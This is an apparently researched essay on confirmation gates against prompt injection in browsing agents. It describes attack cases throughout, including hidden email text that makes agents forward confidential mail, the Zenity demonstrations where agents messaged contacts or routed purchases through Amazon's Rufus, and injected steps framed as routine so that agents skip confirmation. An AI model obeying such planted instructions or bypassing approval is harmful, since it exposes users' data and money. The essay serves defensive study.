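# User confirmation gates as a defence against prompt injection in browsing agents

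## How a web page can misdirect a browsing agent, and what a confirmation is meant to do

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI released one called Operator to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2025 and made it part of ChatGPT that July. Anthropic offers one as a browser extension, Claude in Chrome, and Google has built one into Chrome. People use these agents to order groceries, fill in forms and work through their email.

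The same access makes the agents worth attacking. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in a web page, and the agent may follow them. One common safeguard is the confirmation gate, a step where the agent must stop and get the user's approval before it takes a specified action. Developers place gates before consequential actions, those that change something outside the agent or are hard to undo, such as making a payment, sending a message, deleting something or disclosing data.

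### One channel for the user and the page

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator as working in a loop of perception, reasoning and action. Software takes a screenshot of the browser and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model works from. The model then reasons about the next step, using current and past screenshots and its own earlier actions, and produces an action such as a click, a scroll or typing. The loop repeats until the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

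The model only proposes actions. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes the version of the loop that Google offers to developers. The developer's application sends the user's prompt and a screenshot to the model in one request, and the model returns a suggested action. The application carries out the action, captures the new state of the screen and sends that back for the next round. Developers can place a gate between proposal and execution, when the application, which is ordinary software, can still drop the action.

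The user's words and the page's contents reach the model together in a single request, and nothing in the model keeps them apart. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes which part is the command and which part is data, so the database engine never runs the data. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate, the model processes that sentence in the same way as the rest of the text.

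Developers can mark page content as untrusted and train the model to prefer the user's instructions, and Google does both in Chrome. The model then usually follows the user, but a particular page can still mislead it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable", because it can't plan without reading untrusted pages.

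In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a page, a review or an email, and the agent obeys them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent and needs no access to it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks this kind of attacker as the most constrained in its survey but also as highly realistic, and describes web agents as especially susceptible because they take in arbitrary content from anywhere. Parker mentions that injections can appear in user reviews and third-party frames, so a reputable shop may host an attack without knowing it.

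Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry but also contains instructions in white text, which the user cannot see and the agent processes like any other text. The instructions are to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent complies, those emails are sent while the user is still waiting for the drafts. This requires no stolen password, and the forwarding looks to the mail service like the user's own activity.

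Anthropic's case is an illustration, but OpenAI produced a similar one in testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program the company trained to search for injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

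### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company selling computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

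The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf with no way to tell its own permissions from the user's. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into using its authority for them. In the email example, the agent is the deputy, its authority is its access to the user's open mailbox, and the vendor's message corresponds to the file name.

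The comparison does not extend to Hardy's solution, which was to give the program a separate token of authority for each file, so that it must specify which authority it is using whenever it writes. A language model cannot reliably do the equivalent, which would be to label each of its intentions as coming from the user or from the page. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do, since they cannot rule out the confusion.

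Developers train models to resist injected text, but they do not claim that training fully solves the problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The attacks have also become harder to recognise. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people, so a filter looking for suspicious phrases will miss many of them.

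If the model cannot be trusted to resist injected instructions, something outside it has to restrict its actions. David C quotes a strict rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read a stranger's email would then be unable to forward the user's mail. This would stop the attack, but also much of what people want an email agent to do. A confirmation gate is less strict. It lets the agent keep its privileges but requires the user's approval before each dangerous action.

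### What a confirmation gate is, and four things it is not

At Operator's launch, the gate was a question in the chat. In one sample from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent drafts an email asking for a password reset, then stops, tells the user that the draft is ready and asks whether to send it. If the user says no, the agent does not send the email.

Confirmations were first meant to catch the model's own mistakes. The system card divides risks into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks by websites, and it lists confirmations under model mistakes. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI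 says its mitigations, chiefly confirmations, cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. It claims less for them against hostile websites, describing confirmations and the related measures as "speed bumps" for attackers.

The difference in wording is justified. A model that picks the wrong recipient by accident has no tendency to hide the mistake and will normally still stop and ask for confirmation, but an attacker can write the injected text to anticipate the confirmation question.

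Four other controls often appear beside confirmations in product documentation and are easy to confuse with them. One of these, site permissions, governs where the agent may work. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user can grant standing permission for a whole website, but the agent will still ask before certain actions there, such as downloading a file. A site permission would not stop the email attack, because the user wanted the agent to work in the mailbox and the forwarding happens there.

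Refusing whole types of task is a blunter control than asking for confirmation. OpenAI launched Operator with training to decline banking transactions and decisions on job applications (*Introducing Operator*, 2025), and Anthropic's guide prohibits purchases and permanent deletions even if the user has permitted them. Because the agent doesn't ask for confirmation, the user can't approve these tasks carelessly, but a user who wants to buy something must do it without the agent.

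With takeover, the user gets the controls back and performs the step in person. Operator requests this for passwords and payment details, and takes no screenshots of what the user enters. The distinction from a confirmation lies in who acts afterwards. A user who approves a payment relies on the agent to make the payment described, whereas a user who has taken over presses the button. (That user may of course be pressing it on a form which the agent filled in wrongly.)

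Finally, watch mode requires the user to keep the page in view while the agent works on a sensitive site such as an email service. The agent does not ask the user about individual actions. In the email example, the user would have to notice the forwarding among the agent's other clicks and stop it in time.

Real products combine these controls. When Chrome's agent reaches a payment page, it may ask the user for permission or hand them the last step. Google's developer interface can return a proposed action with a safety verdict that allows the action, requires the user's confirmation or blocks it. The controls fail in different ways, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

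### The argument for gates, in five premises

The argument for confirmation gates as a defence against prompt injection is that even if the agent is fooled, the user will see what it is about to do and refuse. This argument rests on five premises.

1. Every seriously harmful action belongs to a gated class.
2. The gate appears even when injected text has misdirected the agent.
3. The request for approval describes the action truly.
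4. The user notices that the action is harmful and refuses.
5. What runs is what the user approved.

If all five hold, an injected instruction cannot do serious harm without the user's informed consent. The gate does not prevent that harm if even one of them fails, as the example of the forwarded emails shows.

Forwarding mail means sending a message, and OpenAI and Google both require confirmation before an agent sends one. But confidential text can leave a mailbox without anyone sending a message. Parker points out that a web address composed by the model can carry private data, and Chrome therefore restricts such addresses to known public ones. In a browser without that restriction, an injection could make the agent disclose the text just by opening a page, and a user who had to approve every page would soon give up on the agent.

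The second premise is doubtful when the model itself must request confirmation. OpenAI says Operator's model is trained to seek confirmation before finalising any action with external side effects. The model that has just read the vendor's hidden text must therefore also recognise that the forwarding needs confirmation. If the injection has led it to treat forwarding as part of the user's request, and perhaps as something the user has already agreed to, it may not request confirmation. The same error then causes the harmful action and bypasses the gate, so this kind of safeguard is not independent of the model's resistance to injection.

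The third premise fails if the gate appears but misdescribes the action. For example, the request might read "Send the replies to your meeting requests?" when approving it would forward the confidential emails. Even a careful user would reasonably approve, because nothing in the request mentions the forwarding.

For the fourth premise, suppose that the request is accurate and gives the outside address in full, but the user has approved a dozen harmless requests that morning and approves this one too. OpenAI advises Atlas users to pause at each request and check that the action is correct and the information appropriate to share. This advice is sensible, but it also shows how much of the defence depends on the user. In Anthropic's example, the malicious request is easier to spot because the user asked only for drafts, so any request to send something should look odd. If the task had been to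 answer the emails, the request to forward would have appeared among legitimate requests to send.

The fifth premise concerns approvals. The user might read and approve a proper reply to the vendor. If the page then changes before the agent clicks, or the software applies the approval to whatever the agent does next, the agent can send the confidential emails even though the user approved only the reply.

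The argument needs all five premises to hold at once, so fairly good safeguards combine into a mediocre one. If, to take an invented figure, each premise held in nine out of ten attacks where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in 0.9⁵ of attacks, or about 59 per cent. A gate that stops over half of the attacks that get past the model may well be worth having. But attacks are not a random sample. Someone who can try an injection repeatedly against a product will look for the premise that fails most often in that product, and the gate's protection then depends on how often that premise holds.

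## Which actions require approval, and which attacks that stops

The argument for gates first assumes that every seriously harmful action belongs to a class that requires approval. Whether that is true depends on a list the developer wrote in advance. If an attacker can reach a goal using only actions that are not on the list, nothing requires the agent to ask the user for approval.

### The rule behind the lists

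OpenAI's January 2025 policy for Operator is an early example. It separated tasks, which are what the user wants done, such as buying shoes, from actions, which are the steps the model takes, such as searching for the shoes, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. OpenAI sorted both by how much harm they could do to the user or others, and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Buying the wrong shoes would only be frustrating, so OpenAI let Operator buy shoes if it asked first. It judged stock trading too risky even with a confirmation, and prohibited it.

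The policy covered financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events, among other things, and OpenAI tested confirmations on 20 categories of risky action. The model itself worked from a shorter rule in Operator's standing instructions, which Johann Rehberger obtained and Willison published in part in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. It had to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management or moving files, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart.

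Asking the user to confirm only the last step makes sense if the worry is an honest mistake. A wrong size or quantity is still in the cart at checkout, so the user can catch it there with one confirmation instead of ten. Against an attacker, this approach also requires that no harm happens before the final step and that the agent has to take that step itself. Researchers have since found cases where each of these assumptions is false.

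### What the current lists contain

Developers have substantially changed which actions require approval, sometimes by removing actions from the list. When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in 2025, the agent was supposed to ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. Anthropic now forbids the agent from making purchases. It still requires approval before the agent enters potentially sensitive information into a page, but publishing no longer always needs explicit permission.

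The table compares Operator's original rules with the 2026 lists for three current products. The ChatGPT column follows OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and the Chrome column follows Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The Claude column combines Anthropic's permissions guide and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

| Action | Operator (January 2025) | ChatGPT desktop app | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
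|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or payment | Asks | Asks | Asks, or hands the last step to the user | Not allowed |
| Message or post | Asks | Asks | Asks, or hands the last step to the user | Depends on the approval mode |
| Deletion | Asks | Asks | Asks before modifying the user's data | Not allowed if permanent |
| Entering personal data in a page | Not named | Asks | Asks before submitting a form | Asks if the data may be sensitive |
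| Signing in | User takes over | User types the password on the site | Asks before using Google's password manager | 1Password can fill in the login |
| Changing accounts or permissions | Asks | Asks | May hand account creation to the user | Asks; may not create accounts |
| Banking and medical sites | Refuses banking transactions | Asks before using a website | Asks before opening them | Asks before opening financial sites |

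The developers intend their agents to ask before taking these actions, but the agents may not always do so. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" and warns users that the agent might complete a purchase without their permission.

OpenAI has the most specific rule about personal data. ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what information it will share, where it will send it and why, and to ask immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. This protects against injection better than a general permission at the start, because the agent may not encounter the attack until several pages into the task.

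Anthropic's entry for messages differs from the others because approval depends on the mode. A user can have the extension ask before every action, including sending an email. In the automatic mode, which is the default in the newer side panel, the system checks each action for safety and stops only if it finds a problem, so an email that passes the check is sent without the user's approval. Anthropic advises users to supervise the extension closely, or switch back to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. Its pages are also not entirely consistent about sensitive data. One page lets the agent enter it with permission, while another prohibits entering it at all.

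Anthropic's list of forbidden actions includes completing instructions that come from emails or web content. Operator's instructions had a milder rule, which required the model to confirm with the user before following such instructions. Taken literally, either rule would cover every injection, but an agent that has mistaken injected text for the user's request has no reason to apply them. By contrast, software outside the model could also look for the concrete actions that other entries name, such as payments.

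### Six things an attacker might want

A confirmation gate stops an attack only if the attack involves an action on the approval list and the approval request shows the user that something is wrong. The table below assumes that the agent always asks when it should and describes the action truthfully, which is the best case for the gate. Leaks have two rows because they can happen by two different routes.

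| Attacker's goal | Does a gated action occur? | Would a truthful request expose the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted purchase | Yes, where the agent may buy at all | Yes, if it gives the item, price and delivery address |
| A message sent as the user | In most products | Yes, if it shows the recipients and the text |
| A deletion | Yes, or the product forbids it | Yes, if it identifies everything to be deleted |
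| Data leaked by opening an address | Usually not | Rarely; the user would see only a long address |
| Data leaked by typing into a page | Often, if the product treats the data as sensitive | Usually, if it shows the data and the receiving site |
| A falsified summary | No | There is no request |
| A diverted payment that the user asked for | Yes | Only if the user knows the correct payee |

Confirmation gates work best against purchases, messages and deletions unrelated to the user's task. For example, a user who asked for a summary of tablet reviews is unlikely to approve buying a tablet.

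An attack is harder to notice when the user did ask for a deletion. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user tells Operator to delete all emails under a label for GitHub notifications, and Operator replies that it has selected them and is about to delete them. If an injected instruction had led it to select the user's invoices as well, a request to confirm deleting "the selected emails" would still be accurate, and the user would probably approve it. The request would be useful only if it included the labels and the number of emails, and the user remembered roughly how many there should be.

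A diverted payment is even harder to stop. A user might ask the agent to pay a builder's invoice through a web page where an attacker has replaced the account number. The agent asks for approval, giving the correct amount and the account it will pay. The user expects this request, and everything in it is true. Unless they have the builder's account number from another source, they have no reason to refuse, so the gate doesn't stop the attack even though payment requires approval.

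The confirmation gate may not appear when an attack leaks private text through a web address, because the agent only has to open a page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that browsers request, so the private text may stay in the site's records.

Sorting actions by severity and reversibility would wrongly exempt opening a page from approval. Any data sent in the page's address is permanently disclosed, even though opening a page is routine and the user can close the tab. Requiring approval for page visits would not help much either, because the user would see a string of characters and have no way to tell a leak from an ordinary tracking code. Chrome's restriction on model-written addresses is therefore a better answer than confirmation, because it works without asking the user.

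### Data that crosses between sites

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995. It prevents a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other. A user can therefore have a bank open in one tab and an untrustworthy site in the next without that site reading the bank's page. A browsing agent complicates this protection because it may read both sites and type into either.

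Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined how seven products deal with this. They built a set of test websites and, in late January and early February 2026, manually gave each agent the same series of requests. They checked which parts of a page the agent read, including frames embedded from other sites, whether it would type into a page, and what it remembered from earlier pages. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser both with and without Agent Mode, the setting in which ChatGPT operates the page.

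Four of the products read frames from other sites and also entered text when the user asked: Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet browser. An agent that can do both can carry data from one site to another. Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did neither, so an injection would have been able to do much less harm. Copilot had a different weakness, as it was the only agent that freely read tabs from several sites at once. Two of the agents, Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode, could also read the contents of password fields, which the screen shows only as dots.

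On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated the whole transfer in both directions. An outer page obtained content from another site's frame when the agent read the content and entered it into a form. An embedded frame, which on a real page might be an advertisement, also obtained content from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this second direction more worrying, because sites with private data mostly block that data from loading inside another site's page, but many pages with private data carry advertisements.

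The agent only read a page and filled in a form. An approval requirement limited to purchases, deletions and ordinary messages would not have covered either action.

The study is weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could trigger this. To test whether agents would obey a page, the researchers asked them in the prompt to do what the page instructed, which a real victim would be unlikely to type. Atlas complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. For the three that refused, the study shows that the route exists if an injection succeeds, but not how often one would. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not contain a complete injection attack. That is accurate, but it is a weak reason to leave the route open, since OpenAI itself doesn't expect to eliminate injections.

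Roesner and Kohlbrenner also mention that agents often thwarted their simple injection attempts by asking the user to confirm before acting. Gates can therefore catch some of these transfers, and the current lists are better suited to this than Operator's was, since all three developers' agents now ask before entering at least some data. But someone or something has to decide which text is sensitive, and a summary of a user's inbox is harder to recognise as sensitive than a card number. A web page can also read what the agent types before the form is submitted, so a gate at submission may come too late.

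Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a benchmark for data transfers between sites and found that existing agentic browsers frequently break the same-origin policy in benign settings as well as under attack. Often the user's task requires the transfer. Booking a hotel for a conference means taking dates from one site and typing them into another, and Google tells users that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with them. A gate on every transfer would therefore mostly interrupt work the user had asked for. Wang and colleagues instead propose enforcing the policy in the browser, and they report that their version does so with little loss of usefulness or speed.

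The falsified summary, the only goal in the table that requires no action by the agent, also came up in the Washington study. Several products keep a history of the user's chats and draw on it later. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it correctly listed seven that it had collected from past conversations and visited pages. They point out that a malicious page could have added a false one. A more serious version would be a phishing page that gives a fake telephone number for the user's bank. If the user asks the agent for the number weeks later and calls the fake one, the agent has only answered a question, and the user has taken the consequential step.

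### A purchase by way of another assistant

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, presented attacks on browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one test, reported in Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers got OpenAI's Atlas browser to add a delivery address and put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus placed it.

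The gate worked as OpenAI had designed it. It covered purchases made by the agent itself, but not a message typed into a shop's chat window, even though the outcome for the user was the same. Lists of named actions generally have this problem, because websites keep adding new ways to bring about the same result. Atlas's preparatory steps also went through, including the new delivery address, which would have counted as intermediate under Operator's old rule.

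Cases like Rufus will probably become more common. OpenAI's desktop app can already use "site tools", functions that a website offers directly to an agent so that it doesn't have to click through the page. OpenAI acknowledges that these may expose functions that are not otherwise on the page. It applies the same confirmation requirements to them as to other browser tasks, and ChatGPT also reviews each call for unauthorised sharing and for actions that don't match the user's request. Checking an action against the request is closer to what the Amazon case needed than checking whether the agent is about to press a particular button, but it is harder to get right.

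Zenity's test of messaging had a worse result. The user had asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, but hidden instructions on a web page redirected the agent to the user's WhatsApp account, where it sent a message to every contact. According to Gulf News, actions of this kind took place without the user's knowledge. Sending messages had been on OpenAI's list of actions requiring approval since Operator, so the second premise failed: the gate should have appeared and did not. The same may be true of some other results that SC Media reported from the talk, in which Gemini deleted servers the user was renting from Amazon and Atlas made private code repositories public.

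The details are uncertain because press accounts differ. SC Media reports that Atlas ordered an inexpensive item on Amazon and then persuaded Rufus to exchange it for an Xbox, while SecurityWeek supports the version in which Atlas could not press the final purchase button. The outlets also disagree about which product did best. Gulf News names Atlas, and SC Media names Chrome, whose maker was the only one to fix every flaw that Zenity had reported. Zenity (2026) writes that some developers patched quickly while others treated the behaviour as intended.

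Zenity has a commercial interest in these demonstrations, which show that the attacks were possible but not how often they work. It reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its protections and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app, and it scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August, days after the talk. Newer defences might therefore stop these attacks. The Amazon result still matters because a more reliable confirmation on the purchase button would not have changed it.

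### The cost of a longer list

Google has moved towards requiring confirmation for more actions. In April 2026 it listed sending communications, modifying data, submitting web forms, scheduling events and opening sensitive financial or health sites as actions that need confirmation. By July it had added starting a task, so the user now reviews a plan before the agent begins. This review can catch a misunderstanding, but it is less useful against injection because the agent has not yet opened most of the pages that might contain an attack.

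A user of Claude in Chrome can choose to approve every action. This closes most of the gaps in the list, though not the falsified summary. However, Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in its newer side panel. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, users can choose how often the agent asks before using a website. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that asking every time is the default, that consequential actions need separate confirmation whatever the setting, and that OpenAI discourages allowing all sites.

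Confirmation requests are more disruptive when an agent works while the user is away. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that a task can continue after users close their computer, but pauses when it needs confirmation. Someone who delegates a task before bed and finds in the morning that it stopped after five minutes to ask permission to submit a search form is likely to look for a way to turn confirmations off.

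Some additions to the list are also less valuable than others. Suppose an agent opens 40 pages and makes one payment during a task. With a gate on payments, the user gets one question and can judge the answer from the price and the item. Extending the gate to page visits adds 40 questions, nearly all about harmless pages, and an address that leaked data would look like any other long address. Actions are left off the lists partly because they are so common and so hard for a person to judge, which is also why asking about them would do little good. Users who get used to approving the extra questions could then approve the payment out of habit.

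Some researchers would have software answer some approval requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab) argues that conventional permission models are inadequate for agents. The team ran a user study of what influences people's permission decisions and built a model to predict them. A good predictor would allow more actions to require approval without interrupting the user more often. But each request the model settles would rest on a prediction of the user's answer, and an attack that resembles the user's ordinary activity could be approved.

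## Who decides when to ask, and how injected text leads an agent to skip the question

The argument for confirmation gates also assumes that the gate appears even when injected text has misdirected the agent. That assumption failed in Zenity's newsletter test, where Atlas messaged all of the user's WhatsApp contacts even though OpenAI's list of actions requiring approval included sending messages. Such a list works only if something checks each of the agent's steps against it, and products differ in what does the checking.

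With a model-triggered gate, the agent's own model determines when to ask the user for confirmation. The developer trains the model on examples of when to ask, or writes a policy into its instructions, and the gate appears only if the model judges that the next step requires confirmation. With a code-triggered gate, ordinary software checks each action the model proposes and stops it for approval if it meets a fixed rule, regardless of the model's other output. For example, a rule might require approval before the browser submits any form containing the user's home address.

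Whether the model or separate software decides when to ask, the agent would normally stop before sending an email. But when injected text has misled the model, the same misunderstanding can keep it from asking. Software that checks where a form will be sent does not interpret the page's prose, so the prose cannot affect the check.

Developers still have a good reason to let the model decide when to ask. A model can work out that an unlabelled icon deletes a file, or that clicking "Continue" on a particular page places an order, so nobody has to write a rule for every website. OpenAI chose this kind of gate for Operator and has published several measurements of how well it works.

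### How often the model asks when nobody is attacking it

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks across its 20 categories of risky action and found that the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it, a measure called recall. If the categories were about equal in size, the model went ahead without asking in roughly 49 tasks. OpenAI gave no figure for precision, the share of the model's questions that were warranted. Precision matters too, because a model that asked before every click would have 100 per cent recall.

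OpenAI's other figure, a cut of about 90 per cent in the risk from the model's own mistakes, is harder to assess because OpenAI does not explain how it calculated it. The test without safeguards had produced only 13 errors, so the estimate can't be precise. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices it, so the figure also depends on what OpenAI assumed about users.

OpenAI reported both figures as results on model mistakes, not on performance under attack. It tested injections separately, on 31 scenarios, by checking whether the model followed the planted instructions. OpenAI called confirmations and the related measures "speed bumps" for attackers, but it had tested these safeguards against accidents.

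One sample from the system card shows a confirmation stopping an injection. The user asked Operator to check their email, and one message contained a request to complete a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether it should open the link, but it described the message as an email from the user about a survey the user had requested. The model had apparently accepted the email's description of itself and asked anyway. If it had also treated the supposed request as approval, it would have had no reason to ask.

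In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to its newer o3 model and repeated the confirmation test. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model asked for confirmation in 94 per cent of cases, including every financial transaction in the set. The company now described confirmations as one of several "base layers of defense" against injection. This phrase is more confident than "speed bumps", although OpenAI had used the same test.

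OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0 per cent for the agent added to ChatGPT that July. OpenAI says this underestimates the true rate because of limitations in the evaluation. Recall was higher for the most serious actions, at 100 per cent for completing financial transactions and for editing permissions, and 99.9 per cent for sending high-stakes messages. The card also reports 90.8 and 92.1 per cent for the two versions of Operator, compared with 92 and 94 in earlier documents. The test or its scoring had evidently changed, so the figures in different cards can't be read as a trend.

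The ChatGPT agent card lists confirmations among the agent's defences against prompt injection, but its evidence for them comes from tests of the agent's own mistakes. The model asked the user to confirm every payment in an ordinary test. Without monitors or other safeguards, however, it resisted 67 per cent of a difficult set of injection attacks in which it would have had to fetch private data before leaking it. OpenAI does not report how often the model asked the user first in these attacks.

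### A written policy, and what it changed

In March 2026 OpenAI changed how its model learns when to ask. Earlier models acquired a single confirmation policy in training, whereas the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to follow written policies included in its instructions. OpenAI supplies one for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can supply their own. OpenAI can then correct a gap in the policy quickly, and developers can make the model ask more often in a sensitive product, such as one that handles medical records. The gate is still model-triggered, because the model reads the policy and decides whether the next action falls under it.

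OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares agents with and without such a policy. OpenAI tested the models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, browsing and project management. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and some easily confused resources, but each could be completed safely. The table gives the rate of unintended outcomes for Astra, the company's current flagship model, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

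| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four-fifths of unauthorised transactions but only a little over a third of unauthorised messages and data leaks. This is probably because a payment has a recognisable final step, while the same message can be fine or harmful depending on who receives it and what the user intended. Astra made few of these errors even without the policy, so there was less to prevent. Its rate of data leaks did not fall, but the difference of 0.2 points is too small to mean much.

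These results are more informative than recall because they measure harm rather than how often the model asks for confirmation. But the tasks were adversarial only in the sense that OpenAI designed them to be confusing, and the card does not mention planted instructions. The results show that a written policy can make up for a model's carelessness, which is a different problem from an attacker deceiving the model.

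OpenAI has also run Anthropic's models on its internal computer-use safety benchmark, using tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports misaligned outcomes at rates of 9.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 2.4 per cent for Astra and 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor of Anthropic designed and ran this comparison, and it left out the confirmation policy for every model, so the results don't show how often Claude asks in Anthropic's own products.

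### How a harmful step comes to look routine

Injected text can lead an agent to skip the confirmation without telling it to, by presenting the harmful step as an ordinary part of what the user asked for. The model then does not classify the step as sensitive or detect any conflict with its instructions, so it does not apply the confirmation policy.

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, studied this problem in four web agents, including Operator. Their discussion of confirmations compares an injected redirect to another site with an injected instruction to turn on the user's camera. Agents follow links all the time, so an agent may not ask before following a redirect that seems to help with the task. Turning on the camera is an obviously critical action, so the model is more likely to ask about it, even under injection.

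A redirect may be no less dangerous, since it can take the agent to a phishing site, where the serious harm happens several steps later. In the camera case, the user is protected because the action looks sensitive regardless of the surrounding text. The ordinary tests fit this pattern, since ChatGPT agent almost always asked about payments and permissions but more often failed to ask about other actions.

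In 2025 tests, Shapira and colleagues could steer Operator without triggering a confirmation when the injected text appeared to support the user's task, though its safeguards made complex or high-risk actions much harder to bring about. Newer models resist injection better, but any gate that relies on the model to recognise a sensitive action is weakest where the action's sensitivity depends on context, because the attacker supplies part of that context.

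The user's own request can make this worse. Shapira and colleagues found that agents were more likely to take sensitive actions without asking if the user had said they were stepping away and the agent should take care of things. The user presumably meant this permission to cover the task as they understood it, but a model that has accepted an injected step as part of the task may apply the permission to that step.

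Mozilla saw a similar failure in Tabstack, its service for developers who want an agent to operate websites. In May 2026 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that hidden text on a page could make the agent disclose the user's conversation history when asked for a summary. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* says its engineers read the model's reasoning and found that it had treated the extra steps as a legitimate continuation of the workflow. In this case, the reasoning showed no sign of hesitation that better training in when to ask could have built on.

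### Testing the gate against an attacker who knows the policy

OpenAI has since tested a newer agent under conditions much closer to what the second premise requires. In September 2026, it added an appendix to the Astra card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other work. The attacker was GPT-Red, a program that OpenAI trained to write injections. OpenAI gave it the agent's confirmation policy, the task context and a description of the agent's tools, so that it could write emails to get around the policy. The attack goals included disclosing private information, forwarding mail and diverting payments.

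In one version, each agent received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. OpenAI completed 100 runs, with a total of 16,600 attack emails, and recorded no successful attacks. In the other version, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how the agent had handled the previous draft. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 chains of rewrites, also without success. In the records that OpenAI inspected from the first version, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests, withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user.

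This is better evidence for a model-triggered gate than any of the recall figures, because the attacker was trying to prevent the question. It does not show that the gate always appears. The attempts in a chain build on each other, so it is safer to count chains than attempts, and no successes in 100 independent chains is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The results also don't separate attacks that the model ignored from attacks that it stopped by asking. And the attacks arrived by email, whereas a browsing agent reads whole pages that an attacker may have designed.

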